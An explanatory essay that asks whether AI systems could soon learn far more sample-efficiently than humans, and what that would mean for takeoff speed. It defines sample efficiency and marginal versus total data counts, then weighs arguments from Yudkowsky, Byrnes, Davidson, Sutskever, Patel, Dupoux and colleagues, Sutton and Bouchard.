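# Could language models come to learn far better than humans, and quickly?

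## What a learning process is, and how it differs from knowledge and skill

A large language model, the kind of neural network that chatbots and coding agents run on, continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. Its training text includes more grammar books than any linguist will open in a career, and it can answer questions about a great many languages. A person who arrives on a remote island with one grammar of the local language and no other preparation knows far less about languages than the model does, but may still be speaking the new one within a year or so. How much the model would gain from a single book on a language absent from its training text depends on its learning process, meaning whatever turns experience into new ability.

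Researchers have tried something close to this with Kalamang, a newly documented language that was not in the models' training data. Tanzer and colleagues had claimed that a model could learn to translate Kalamang from a grammar book placed in its input. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) separated the 500-page book's explanations of grammar from its thousand or more translated example sentences. Without the translated sentences, quality fell by up to 8 points on ChrF++, a score for how closely a translation's letters and words match a reference. Adding the explanations to the sentences raised the score by 0.7 points for translation into Kalamang and lowered it by 0.3 for translation into English, which is almost no effect. So the models learned from the translated sentences and got almost nothing from the explanations, though explaining the rules of a language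 is a large part of why people write grammars. Far stronger models have appeared since 2024, so these figures are out of date.

A learning process produces knowledge and skill, but having a lot of either doesn't prove that the process was good. A poor learner with a large library and unlimited time can end up knowing more than a good learner with a week. Board games show the difference. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from the research group Forethought, points out that a network trained on chess is bad at Go. But AlphaZero, the learning algorithm that can train a network to master chess, can also train one to master Go.

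People who ask how well a model learns may mean any of several abilities. Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance, so someone who can drive after thirty hours of practice is more sample-efficient than someone who needs ninety. In-context learning is improvement at a task from material in the model's current input, such as a grammar book pasted into the conversation, without any change to the network itself. Generalisation is how well what a learner picks up from some cases applies to cases unlike them. Suppose the training text contains the sentence "ixlthubs live in the water", about an invented animal. A model that has merely stored the sentence can repeat it, but one that generalises will also rate it more likely that ixlthubs live in the Pacific and less likely that they survive on land.

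Forethought rates AI systems below people on both sample efficiency and generalisation. It suspects the two are intertwined, since both weaknesses show up where data is scarce.

Developers now prepare large amounts of data for the kinds of work they want a model to do. If a system could learn any job from as little data as a new employee gets, developers would not need to prepare its skills in advance. Forethought argues that companies could gather the data it did need within a few months.

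### What changes inside the model

A neural network consists largely of weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. GPT-3, the model OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. Weights start as random numbers. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns probabilities to possible next tokens (a token is the unit of text a model reads, about three quarters of an English word). The training program compares those probabilities with the actual next token, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. GPT-3 was pretrained on 300 billion tokens, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). Through this process, the weights come to encode grammar, facts and some arithmetic without a programmer entering them.

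Post-training changes the weights again, this time using demonstrations of good answers, people's ratings of answers, or problems whose answers a program can check. In one form, reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Before GPT-3, developers usually taught a model each new task by fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of that task alone. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that this typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Some developers now use low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of new ones on top of them. This is still a change in weights, and it outlasts any one conversation.

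Once developers release a model, its weights stop changing. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a magazine article from around the start of 2026, explains that even praising an answer during a chat changes no weights. Memory features don't change them either, because they save notes in a separate database and feed them back to the model as text. The activations, the temporary values that the network computes as text passes through it, do change during a conversation. Each prediction draws on the activations from earlier text in the context window, the stretch of text that a model can take in at once, so an example near the top can alter an answer further down. When the conversation ends, its effect on the model ends too. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 an invented verb, "to screeg", meaning to swing a sword at something, and asked for a sentence that used it. The model wrote one with a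 past tense it had formed itself, "screeghed", without any change to its weights.

It is debatable whether picking up a task from the context window counts as learning. Transformer uses the word only for changes in weights. Brown and colleagues also use it for the context window, but they could not tell whether GPT-3 learns new tasks there or only recognises tasks it met in training. They describe a spectrum, with defining nonsense words probably near the end where the skill is new, while the ability to translate must come from pretraining. They add that nobody is sure how much people learn from scratch. If a learning process is whatever turns experience into *new* ability, the context window qualifies when its examples teach the model something, but not when they only indicate which existing skill to use. A test score alone rarely distinguishes these cases.

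### Counting examples

Sample efficiency becomes a number once someone fixes a task and a level of error. Write n(e) for the number of examples a learner needs to bring its error down to e. If a spam filter needs 10,000 labelled emails to get its mistakes down to 2%, then n(0.02) = 10,000 for that filter. Suppose a better method gets there with 500. Its data-efficiency multiplier over the old one is the ratio of the two counts:

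M(e) = n₁(e) / n₂(e) = 10,000 / 500 = 20

Here n₁ is for the old method and n₂ is for the better one. The unit can be emails, tokens, games or hours of driving, as long as the numerator and denominator use the same one.

The multiplier depends heavily on the shape of the learning curve. Suppose error falls with the amount of data n as e = c·n^(−a), where c sets the height of the curve and a its steepness. Then n(e) = (c/e)^(1/a). If a new method halves c, it makes half the errors at every amount of data, and its multiplier is 2^(1/a), which is 4 when a is 0.5 and 1,024 when a is 0.1. On the flatter curve, a developer could accurately describe the same improvement as half the errors or about a thousandth of the data. If the two methods also differ in steepness, the multiplier changes with e, so no single figure describes the improvement. If a method's error levels off above e, no amount of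 data is enough to reach e, so n(e) is infinite.

This last case matters when comparing people with models. In 2026, a reader commenting on an essay about sample efficiency on Dwarkesh Patel's site observed that no person could come close to a language model at predicting the next token. If e is the error on that task, n(e) is infinite for a human and the model wins by default. The reader suggested learning a language in context as a more realistic test and guessed, without offering data, that models already do better on it. Whether or not that guess is right, a comparison is only worth making on a task that both learners can do.

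n(e) also depends on which data we count. AlphaZero learned from an enormous number of games that it played against itself. Its n(e) is far more games than any person could play in a lifetime if we include those games, and zero if we include only examples that people supplied, even though the learning algorithm is the same. Self-generated practice uses computing time but no human examples, so the right count depends on which of these is scarce.

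### Total and marginal efficiency

The starting point for counting data matters even more than the unit. Total efficiency counts all the data a learner has consumed since its weights were random, while marginal efficiency counts only the data it uses to learn one more skill, given what it already has.

Contributors to an online forum arrived at this distinction in 2020 and 2021, when one of them asked why everybody described deep learning as inefficient with data. GPT-3 seemed able to recall the names of people who could not have appeared very often in its training text, and other language models could reproduce strings that occurred in a single document. Another contributor answered that GPT-3 was very inefficient overall, because it had been trained on over a thousand times as much text as a person gets through in a lifetime, but that after this training it could learn a new text task about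 as easily as a person.

The questioner objected that people also learn from speech and from some two decades of seeing, so a count of text alone leaves out most of a person's data. The reply was that anyone who counts all of a person's experience must also count everything the person learned from it, including walking, and that the human was well ahead on either basis. The exchange ended with the questioner objecting that nobody had trained a brain-sized network on a human range of experience, so nobody knew how well it would do.

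The claim about marginal efficiency overstated GPT-3's ability. Brown and colleagues found that even with several examples in its prompt, the model did little better than chance on some comparison tasks, such as judging whether two sentences use a word in the same sense.

GPT-3's results on TriviaQA, a set of factual quiz questions, show how much the marginal and total counts can differ. The model answered 64.3% correctly from an instruction alone, 68.0% after one worked example and 71.2% after several. The marginal count n(0.32) is therefore one example, while the total count is that example plus 300 billion tokens of training. A single quiz question with its answer cannot have taught the model the answers to the others. Presumably the example showed what form an answer should take, and the facts were already in the weights.

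Human skills also build on earlier learning. In a 2026 online exchange about self-driving cars, *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes people who learn to drive in thirty hours as "fine-tuned on driving" after roughly two decades of pretraining. In general, if pretraining takes P units of data and each later skill takes m more, a learner that acquires k skills has used P/k + m units per skill. With enough skills, P/k becomes negligible. Total efficiency, which includes pretraining, is the right measure for judging whether brains learn by a better method than networks do, but m is the right measure for estimating how soon an existing system could take on an unfamiliar job.

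### Chollet's definition of intelligence

A marginal count leaves out what a learner already has when it starts. The AI researcher François Chollet thinks this hides what is worth measuring. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring skills over a range of tasks, relative to its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalisation. Priors are what a learner assumes, or has built in, before it sees the data. Experience is the data it then receives. Generalisation difficulty depends on how much the cases it must handle differ from those it has met. A system therefore counts as more intelligent if it reaches the same skill with less built-in help and less practice, or if the same practice lets it handle less familiar cases.

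Priors and experience have to be taken into account because developers can otherwise use unlimited amounts of either to produce skill, according to ARC Prize, the organisation behind Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmark. The benchmark's puzzles are supposed to require only priors close to the ones people are born with. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans.

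In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, one speaker doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to the efficient acquisition of skill, but grants that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. That seems right, but whether machines could out-learn people is a narrower question, which requires an account of learning and not a definition of intelligence. Chollet's accounting is also hard to apply in practice. It includes a pretrained model's hundreds of billions of training tokens, so for a person it would have to include whatever evolution built into the brain, and there is no agreed way to express that in examples.

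### "Far beyond human level" and "rapidly"

In this report, a system learns far beyond human level if capable adults need at least ten times as much data as it does to reach the same error, across many tasks that are new to both. In the notation above, the human n(e) divided by the system's n(e) is at least 10. These counts include only data used to learn the new task, not the adult's lifetime of experience or the system's pretraining. Ten is a convention, chosen to exceed a gap that an odd choice of task or an unusually slow group of volunteers might explain. A huge lead on one family of puzzles would not meet this definition, and neither would speed alone. A model that gets through a textbook in seconds but needs a hundred textbooks where a student needs one learns less efficiently than the student.

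"Rapidly" means that the ratio climbs from 1, which is parity in learning, to 10 within months or at most a few years. Forethought uses "parity" differently, for the point at which an AI company would make about as much research progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. It expects that AIs at that point will still need much more data than a person to learn a new skill, but will make up for this with their numbers, speed and knowledge. If that is right, AIs will reach parity in research some time before they reach parity in learning, and the period that "rapidly" describes begins only at the later date.

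## The view that a learner far better than humans could come quickly

Three writers hold this view for different reasons, so an objection that defeats one argument may not defeat the others. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about superhuman AI since the 2000s, bases his argument on how similar human brains are to one another. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues to future AI, thinks the brain runs a learning algorithm that researchers could find and then quickly improve on. Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought essay on data bottlenecks, expects AI systems to do the research that produces a better learning method.

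### The village idiot and Einstein

In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Yudkowsky describes a chart he used to draw in lectures. It puts a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end of a line of intelligence that extends far to the right. People usually picture a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. Yudkowsky bases his chart on brain design, since Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and perhaps differ by a few minor genetic tweaks, while a chimpanzee's brain differs from both by much more. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the chart at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein belonged far off to the right.

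Yudkowsky argues that minds could be far better than Einstein's because people make such poor use of what they have. Evolution shaped the brain for hunting and for arguing over shares of the meat, and people need their full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. If an important insight takes five minutes, someone awake for sixteen hours a day could have 5,760 a month, and nobody comes close. He also says that Einstein got far less out of his sensory data than was possible, which is a claim about sample efficiency, but he offers no measurement to support it.

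The chart has no units and doesn't mention time, but many readers took it as a forecast that an AI Einstein would come almost immediately after an AI village idiot. Yudkowsky's other statements encouraged this reading. In a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he predicted a sudden local jump in AI capability over weeks or hours rather than years or decades. To get the readers' forecast from the chart, one has to assume that an engineer who has built one brain can soon build another with a similar design.

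Language models seemed to test that assumption, and they took years to cross the human range. In 2025 Yudkowsky agreed on social media that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". He later confirmed that he meant the time needed to cross the human range, not the room for improvement above it. In his defence, he said that this time was less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years, and that models had arguably reached the level of the village idiot only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024.

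One participant in the forum discussion that followed thought he had conceded too much. The participant argued that performance depends on at least two things, knowledge and intelligence (meaning something close to sample efficiency), and that a great deal of knowledge can make up for mediocre intelligence. On this view, models compete with people in many fields while still learning poorly because they have absorbed so much, including know-how about solving problems. The participant thought they crossed the human range slowly because performance responds less to extra knowledge than to extra intelligence.

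Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, gave a similar diagnosis when Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him for *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025). He imagined two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel and Sutskever expected the second student to have the better career. Sutskever said models are like the first student, only more so, since developers collect every competition problem they can find and generate more.

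If models improved mostly by gaining knowledge, then the years they took to cross the human range of *performance* are weak evidence about how fast a system would cross the human range of *learning ability*. Yudkowsky's claim is untested for learning ability, so the rise of language models neither refutes nor supports it. To judge the claim, we would need to know how much people differ in the number of examples they need to learn something. If the slowest adults needed ten times as many examples as the quickest to learn an unfamiliar task, the human range would be as wide as the lead that counts here as "far beyond human level", and it would be odd to call it tiny.

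The weak point of this defence is its assumption that learning ability can be separated from knowledge. Another participant in the same discussion doubted that people have a general problem-solving ability apart from the particular things they know. They pointed out that human infants stand out from chimpanzees less for solving problems than for copying others, even copying actions that serve no purpose, and that people find it hard to transfer a skill to a distant field. If learning ability is largely accumulated know-how, it should rise gradually as knowledge does, without a sudden second crossing.

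*Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* defends the small gap with evidence from people instead. In 1905, while working full-time in a patent office, Einstein proposed light quanta, explained Brownian motion and introduced special relativity. His brain did not need three times as much training computation as an ordinary physics professor's. So in at least one kind of learner, a small change in settings can greatly increase what the learner achieves.

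Commenters raised two objections to this. The first is that Einstein's lead in achievement may exaggerate his lead in ability, because whoever is slightly ahead of everybody else gets to the open discoveries first. The second, which seems to me harder to answer, is that evolution never selected people for abstract physics, so a chance variation could make a human brain much better at it with few drawbacks. Developers already tune their models for abstract reasoning, so the models probably already have many of the improvements that evolution did not select for in humans.

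### A brain-like algorithm, not yet found

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes predicts that a different kind of AI from language models will go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in zero to two years. By superintelligent, he means able to figure things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He doesn't expect language models to come close to this. He calls the scenario by an old phrase, "brain in a box in a basement", because he thinks a small group with little hardware could bring it about.

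Byrnes argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", citing the human cortex as evidence. He describes the cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings, with about 100 million repeating units of six or so layers each. For readers who reject this description, the argument can rest on the whole brain instead, since its design has to fit into a fairly small genome and had little time to change after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. People with brains of that one design invented farming, science and rockets. A person piloting an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot gets better at it within hours, without anyone running a research project to adapt the human brain to robots. Byrnes expects a future AI to be able to learn unfamiliar tasks in the same way.

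The next premise is that researchers have not found this algorithm and that language models don't contain it. Byrnes says that dozens of theories of the cortical layers contradict one another, and that the simulations based on them are toy models. He says language models get almost all their power from imitating human text, which makes them capable quickly but leaves it unclear how they could go beyond what people already know. He also says they will never reach superintelligence, but does not argue for that claim there. He responds to the objection that someone would already have found such a valuable algorithm. He notes that people took a surprisingly long time to put wheels on suitcases, and that confusion about cause and effect in statistics lasted for decades before Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple framework.

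Byrnes also guesses that one consumer gaming GPU, the graphics card in a home computer, would be enough to run a system with human ability at human speed, and even to train it from scratch. Elsewhere he puts the training computation at a thousandth of what developers used for language models in 2022. His earlier essay *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* explains why he thinks one card could run such a system. He estimates that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ spikes pass through the brain's synapses each second, and treats 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations a second as a very conservative upper limit on what the machine would need. An RTX 4090 gaming card performs 8.3 × 10¹³. For memory, he argues that the brain's 100 trillion synapses hold at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, which would fit into 12.5 gigabytes. A commenter on the essay replied that only a small share of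 synapses is active at any moment, and that a graphics card handles such sparse activity very differently from a brain, so the two totals can't be compared directly.

Byrnes expects training from random settings to adult ability to take a couple of weeks. If one card runs the algorithm at human speed, fitting twenty years of experience into two weeks would take around 500 cards working in parallel, or fewer if the system needed less experience than a person does. Many companies and universities could afford 500 cards, though most individuals could not.

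The last premise is that getting from the new method's first impressive results to superintelligence would take little research. Byrnes guesses 0 to 30 person-years, whereas AI 2027, a scenario that expects a fast takeoff from language models, imagines millions. He compares the method to AlphaZero, which started from nothing. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but getting it well past that level takes very little more, because there is no reason for a method that doesn't copy people to level off at human ability. He allows that a single training run might pass both points within the same week. AI that improves itself could shorten the process, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

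The usual reply, which Byrnes associates with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is that progress would be smooth because developers would use extra speed, size and copies before a system reached human level, to compensate for whatever it still did badly. Byrnes answers that smooth progress requires an obstacle that is slow to remove, one that lets the system do impressive things but keeps it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. He can't see what that obstacle would be. I don't find this argument very convincing, since nobody knows how the algorithm works and its obstacles are presumably just as unknown.

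The argument depends on some premises more than others. If the hardware guess is wrong by a factor of a thousand, a small group in a basement couldn't make the jump, but a well-funded company still could. If the cortex turns out to depend on a large stock of specialised, inherited machinery, there is no simple core to discover, and the rest of the argument fails too. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* quotes the researcher Beren Millidge as saying that machine learning has already "cracked many of the secrets of the cortex", in which case there may be no large discovery left to cause a jump. Another commenter grants that a new method may come, but expects developers to get it working on huge clusters first. Such a cluster would be automating big parts of AI research more than a year before a gaming card could train a superintelligence, so the world would have some warning.

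Byrnes also may not be predicting a much more *sample-efficient* learner, one that needs far fewer examples. The advantages he lists for AI over people are more neurons, higher speed, stronger curiosity, copying, and merging what the copies have learned. He imagines a system that knows nothing about cryptocurrency, studies it for a day, which for the system amounts to months or years, and ends up understanding it better than any expert. In that time it might have read as much as a human expert, or more. More neurons could plausibly reduce the number of examples it needs, and he does expect it to learn with more depth and insight than anyone. But most of the advantages he lists would produce faster learners, or more of them, with the same sample efficiency.

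### AI that researches learning

Davidson reverses Byrnes's order of events. Byrnes expects a brain-like learner to come first and to be good at AI research as one consequence. He thinks language models will help find it only in the way that search engines and programming tools help. In Davidson's essay for Forethought, AI systems that still learn badly take over AI research and eventually produce a good learner.

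Developers would keep using today's methods, which need a lot of data, until a company's AIs matched its human researchers. The AIs could do this while still learning poorly, because they would have trained on millions of human-written texts about machine learning, billions of lines of code and years' worth of practice environments. They would then speed up work on AI software, and each improvement in the software would speed up the work further. This process is called a software intelligence explosion, and it needs little new hardware. Davidson supposes that it would fit many years of progress into one. He expects training to become about as sample-efficient as human learning only late in the process.

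He names four ways in which the AIs might get there, and thinks that some combination will work:

- Better algorithms for training from scratch. Humans prove that human-level sample efficiency is possible, and Davidson sees many ways in which AI training could exceed it. But it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of language-model training has improved so far, and he is unsure whether this route alone would match people.
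- Better in-context learning. It already takes far fewer examples than training from scratch, though it has large weaknesses. Davidson thinks that it would need "neuralese", meaning that a model would carry forward internal numerical states, something like thoughts, where it now carries forward words. It could then build up new concepts on the job. He considers this likely to work.
- Synthetic data. An AI would take a little real-world data and make much more practice material from it, or, more speculatively, practise in detailed simulations of a workplace. One of his examples is EfficientZero, a game-playing system that plans with a model of the game that it has learned.
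- A new paradigm. If deep learning as a whole runs into a limit on sample efficiency, companies could set huge numbers of AIs searching in parallel for something else.

The synthetic-data route looks sample-efficient only if we don't count practice material the system makes for itself, like AlphaZero's games. Davidson doesn't count it, because a company that wanted to automate a job would lack real-world data. By his count, a large supply of computing power could produce a superb learner without anyone discovering how people learn from so little.

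All four routes rely on the explosion to supply the research. Davidson says that getting AI to match human researchers may take much longer if skills from reinforcement learning continue to transfer poorly, because companies would have to build training data for most parts of a researcher's job. He also says that a shortage of computing power could very plausibly block the explosion. Some improvements to algorithms only help in larger training runs, and the amount of hardware would hardly grow during the explosion. Without an explosion, human researchers could still pursue all four routes, but he would have no particular reason to expect success soon. A learning method that the AIs developed on digital tasks would also have to work on messy real ones, and he thinks it very likely would.

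He also predicts only that AI will learn real-world tasks about as efficiently as people do, "as good as or better". He doesn't predict that it will learn far better than people, for example by needing ten times less data. His argument could be extended, since research could continue after AI matched human learning, and AIs that learned better would presumably do better research. But even if AI reached parity quickly, the speed of progress after that would depend on how much harder each further gain became.

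### Sutskever's student

Sutskever pictures a superintelligence that starts out knowing fairly little and learns whatever job people give it, the way a gifted school-leaver might train as a programmer or a doctor. Davies, in *Sutskever Refuses to Answer the Q*, quotes him describing it as "like a super intelligent 15 year old". This fits what Sutskever told Patel about real fifteen-year-olds, who have seen a tiny fraction of a model's training data and know much less than the model, but know it more deeply and don't make the model's mistakes.

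Sutskever gave Patel a range of 5 to 20 years for a system that learns as well as a person and becomes superhuman as a result. Byrnes says "probably 5–25 years" for his own scenario, and adds that nobody really knows. So two of the people who expect such a learner do not expect it especially soon. Byrnes expects fast progress only once the right method begins to work. Sutskever's range is an estimate of when his system will arrive, and doesn't show how long it would take to go from human-level learning to something far better.

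He thinks a new method is necessary because current models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He calls 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies could reliably improve models by adding data and computation, and he thinks research is now the way forward again. He doubts that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. According to The Decoder (2025), he clarified after the interview that scaling would continue to produce improvements but that "something important" would still be missing.

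Sutskever has not said how to supply it. He told Patel that he has ideas about how models could learn more like people, but that he could not discuss them freely. Davies fairly complains that Sutskever never describes the engineering behind the word "learns". Byrnes at least offers guesses about computation and research effort that others can criticize, and Davidson names possible routes. Sutskever's record, which includes co-authoring the 2012 AlexNet paper that helped start the deep learning boom, is a reason to take his hunch seriously, but it is hard to turn that hunch into a forecast.

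A better learning rule might not be enough to produce a gifted fifteen-year-old, judging by an example Sutskever gave Patel. A man who lost his emotions through brain damage could still talk well and solve puzzles, but he needed hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that emotions may act as a value function, a running estimate of whether things are going well, which lets a learner correct itself long before the final result. Evolution may have hard-coded important parts of it. If people learn quickly largely because of guidance that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to build in, a company would also have to rebuild that guidance or find a substitute.

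## The view that human-level learning is still far off

Byrnes and Sutskever think today's models lack something essential to human learning, but both expect somebody to supply it within about 25 years. Others see the same gap but expect the solution to take longer, or won't predict a date. Their arguments are mostly about how long it will take to build a machine that learns as well as a person, which is a separate question from how fast learning ability would rise after that. Someone could consistently believe that no machine will learn as well as a person before 2060 and that the first one to do so will become ten times better at learning within a year.

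### Better data or a better learner

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel (2026) argues that models have improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data. He doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient over the last few years. He counts reinforcement learning as a way of making data, because the model's own correct attempts become its training material. This works only if some attempts succeed. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem, a thousand attempts will almost always give it nothing to learn from. So developers first pay experts to demonstrate the skill.

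These demonstrations are very specific. Mercor and Surge, two companies that recruit experts to produce training data, have advertised for people to turn old documents into polished Word files and for lawyers to write realistic securities filings. Patel says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write sample answers and grading criteria and explain their reasoning. The model then makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. Patel doesn't think the need to catch up with evolution explains this, because the model has already been pretrained by then, and an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language.

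This is a claim about marginal efficiency, so it bears directly on how soon a model could take on an unfamiliar job. But developers may buy more demonstrations than a model needs to learn a task. A company with millions of customers wants its model to handle odd requests reliably, and will keep buying demonstrations as long as the improvement to the product is worth more than they cost. Patel gives no learning curves for a model and a trainee on the same office task, so we can't use the hundreds of experts he mentions to work out how many times more data a model needs than a person.

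Patel finds more evidence in how quickly weaker developers catch up. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, had reported that open models were only about four months behind the best closed ones. Patel attributes this to distillation, in which rivals collect a leading model's answers through its public interface and train their own models on them. Rivals can't copy training tricks or details of the network's design that way, so he thinks catching up would take longer if those drove progress.

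Distillation can copy a skill regardless of how the first company produced it. Suppose a company found a way to train a model in accounting with a tenth of the usual data. A rival could train on that model's accounting answers and get much of the skill without discovering the method. Rivals would catch up quickly whether the leading companies had better data or better learners, so the four-month lag is weak evidence about which they have.

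Finally, Patel argues that scale can't make models as sample-efficient as people. He calculates from a published scaling law that even making a model infinitely large would reduce the data it needs by only a factor of about ten, while he thinks people are thousands to millions of times more sample-efficient than models. He concludes that humans are on "a different scaling curve altogether", which would mean that developers need a different method.

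Patel doesn't say that finding one will take decades. He also thinks inefficient training can be good business. If a person had to read every public repository on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer, nobody would train them, but a company can train a model once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. AI companies plan to automate common office tasks this way, then automate AI research and let the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. Patel leaves open whether AIs that learn less efficiently than people could do that. He complains that people either dismiss the idea that AI could speed up AI research or assume that it will produce something godlike.

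Forethought thinks such AIs could find a better method, but concedes a difficulty that supports the opposing view. Human-written texts about the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, would help these AIs match human researchers. If the AIs invented a replacement, no tutorials, forum answers or code for it would exist. Poor learners couldn't master the new idea from a handful of their own write-ups, so they might fall below human researchers again at using the techniques they had just created. Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax". It expects the AIs to deal with the problem, for example by generating millions of worked examples of the new technique, and thinks this would slow progress without stopping it. The delay would presumably be long for a new way of learning, since that could make much of the existing literature less useful.

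### What current systems lack

If more data and larger models aren't enough, it would help to know what the missing method must do. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) divides learning into two kinds. System A learns by observation, as babies do when they get better at hearing the sounds of their own language and worse at hearing those of others. System B learns by action, as babies do when they learn to walk by rolling, crawling and wobbling.

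Learning by observation and learning by action each have a weakness that the other can reduce. A learner that only watches can't choose what to look at next and struggles to tell causes from coincidences. One that only acts needs a huge number of attempts even for simple tasks. Observation can help a learner predict what an action will do, so it needs fewer attempts, and action can expose it to more informative data. Game-playing systems such as MuZero already combine the two, but engineers decide in advance how they fit together. Language models go through a long phase of observation in pretraining, then a separate phase of action in reinforcement learning. A toddler with a new toy may switch unaided between trying it out, watching another child, following a parent's instructions and imagining what else the toy could do.

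Dupoux and colleagues propose a controller, System M, to do the switching. It would monitor signals such as prediction error and uncertainty to decide which system should learn and from what. They call learning in AI "outsourced" because researchers and engineers now do this work by choosing the data and the training recipe.

The paper proposes to build all three systems with an imitation of evolution. Write φ for the machine's equivalent of a genome, and Env for its environment:

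(A₀, B₀, M) = Init(φ)

(Aᵢ₊₁, Bᵢ₊₁) = Update(M, Aᵢ, Bᵢ, Env)

The first line creates a newborn learner from φ. The second changes A and B through experience, while M stays fixed for life. An outer search looks for the φ whose learners do best over their whole lives. Each life gives the outer search only one data point, so the search needs millions of simulated lives, each with millions of data points. Partly for this reason, Dupoux and colleagues say fully autonomous learners with a broad scope are "probably decades away".

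The number of data points alone doesn't justify an estimate of decades. A million lives with a million data points each would total a trillion, fewer than the tens of trillions of tokens or more that Patel gives for training a leading model. Building the simulator may be harder, because it has to be realistic enough to teach lessons about the world and run faster than real time.

If engineers currently act as System M, a company could try a shortcut, replacing them with AI agents that gather data, pick a training method and start the run. That might produce a system that trains itself without any simulated evolution. But it could still need thousands of examples for each lesson, because automating the engineers doesn't change how much the network learns from one example. The paper describes its design as a blueprint that needs substantial further work, so the evidence for System M comes mostly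 from animals and from AI systems that do parts of its job.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed would be suspicious of the simulator too. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they call synthetic data "a big mistake". Their reason is the big world hypothesis, which Javed presented in a talk in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023*. It holds that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent that has to act in it. The agent can't store the right response to everything, so it has to use approximations and keep revising them. A simulator is also far smaller than the world, so a system trained in one will meet things that weren't in the simulator.

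Sutton therefore wants agents that learn for as long as they operate. He says "All learning is continual" and finds it odd that the field needs a special term for it. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) outlines his design, in which every component keeps learning and the agent keeps forming new abstractions. The agent also learns a separate step size for each weight, a number that sets how far the weight moves in response to an error. In principle, weights that hold reliable knowledge could then stay nearly still while others adjust quickly. This could reduce catastrophic forgetting, in which networks trained on new material lose what they learned before, as they often do. According to Sequoia Capital, Sutton considers the problem "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm he and his colleagues developed.

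Richard Sutton has founded Oak Lab, which hopes to build an agent that runs on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses (Nichols, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, July 2026). He called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they need "fundamentally new ideas" (The Decoder, *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*).

Continual learning alone would not close the gap that Patel describes, because an agent could update its weights continually and still need a thousand corrections to drop one bad habit. But an agent that has to adapt to a changing world can't wait for thousands of examples of each change, so Sutton and Javed's agent would also need sample efficiency.

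### From "nobody knows how" to "not soon"

Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws the most pessimistic conclusion about dates. Bouchard (2025), in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, lists six problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. Bouchard thinks that human-level AI will take as long as solving all six, and that nobody can predict how long that will be, because nobody can predict progress in basic science. Bouchard also claims that language models have made no progress on any of the six. That seems too strong for data efficiency, since GPT-3 could use an invented verb after reading one definition.

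Bouchard's main example of poor learning is AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 system for the strategy game StarCraft II. It couldn't learn the game from scratch by trial and error, so it first imitated 971,000 games between people, or about 18.5 years of continuous play at ten minutes a game. Then it played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), another essay by Bouchard, compares this with a professional assumed to have played for 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35. Even that impossible schedule adds up to only 23 years of play, so the person would have learned over 2,500 times faster than AlphaStar.

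The 2,500-fold ratio depends on counting self-play. If we count only the games that people supplied, AlphaStar's total is 18.5 years, less than the imaginary professional's 23. Real professionals have played far less than either, so AlphaStar still needed more play than they did, but by a factor much smaller than 2,500.

AlphaStar also shows why learning after deployment matters. Its win rate eventually levelled off, and some top players guessed that, because few players were at its level, it kept meeting the same people, who learned how to beat it. Bouchard thinks the machine has the advantage in a five-game match but would lose that advantage to the human over a hundred games in a month.

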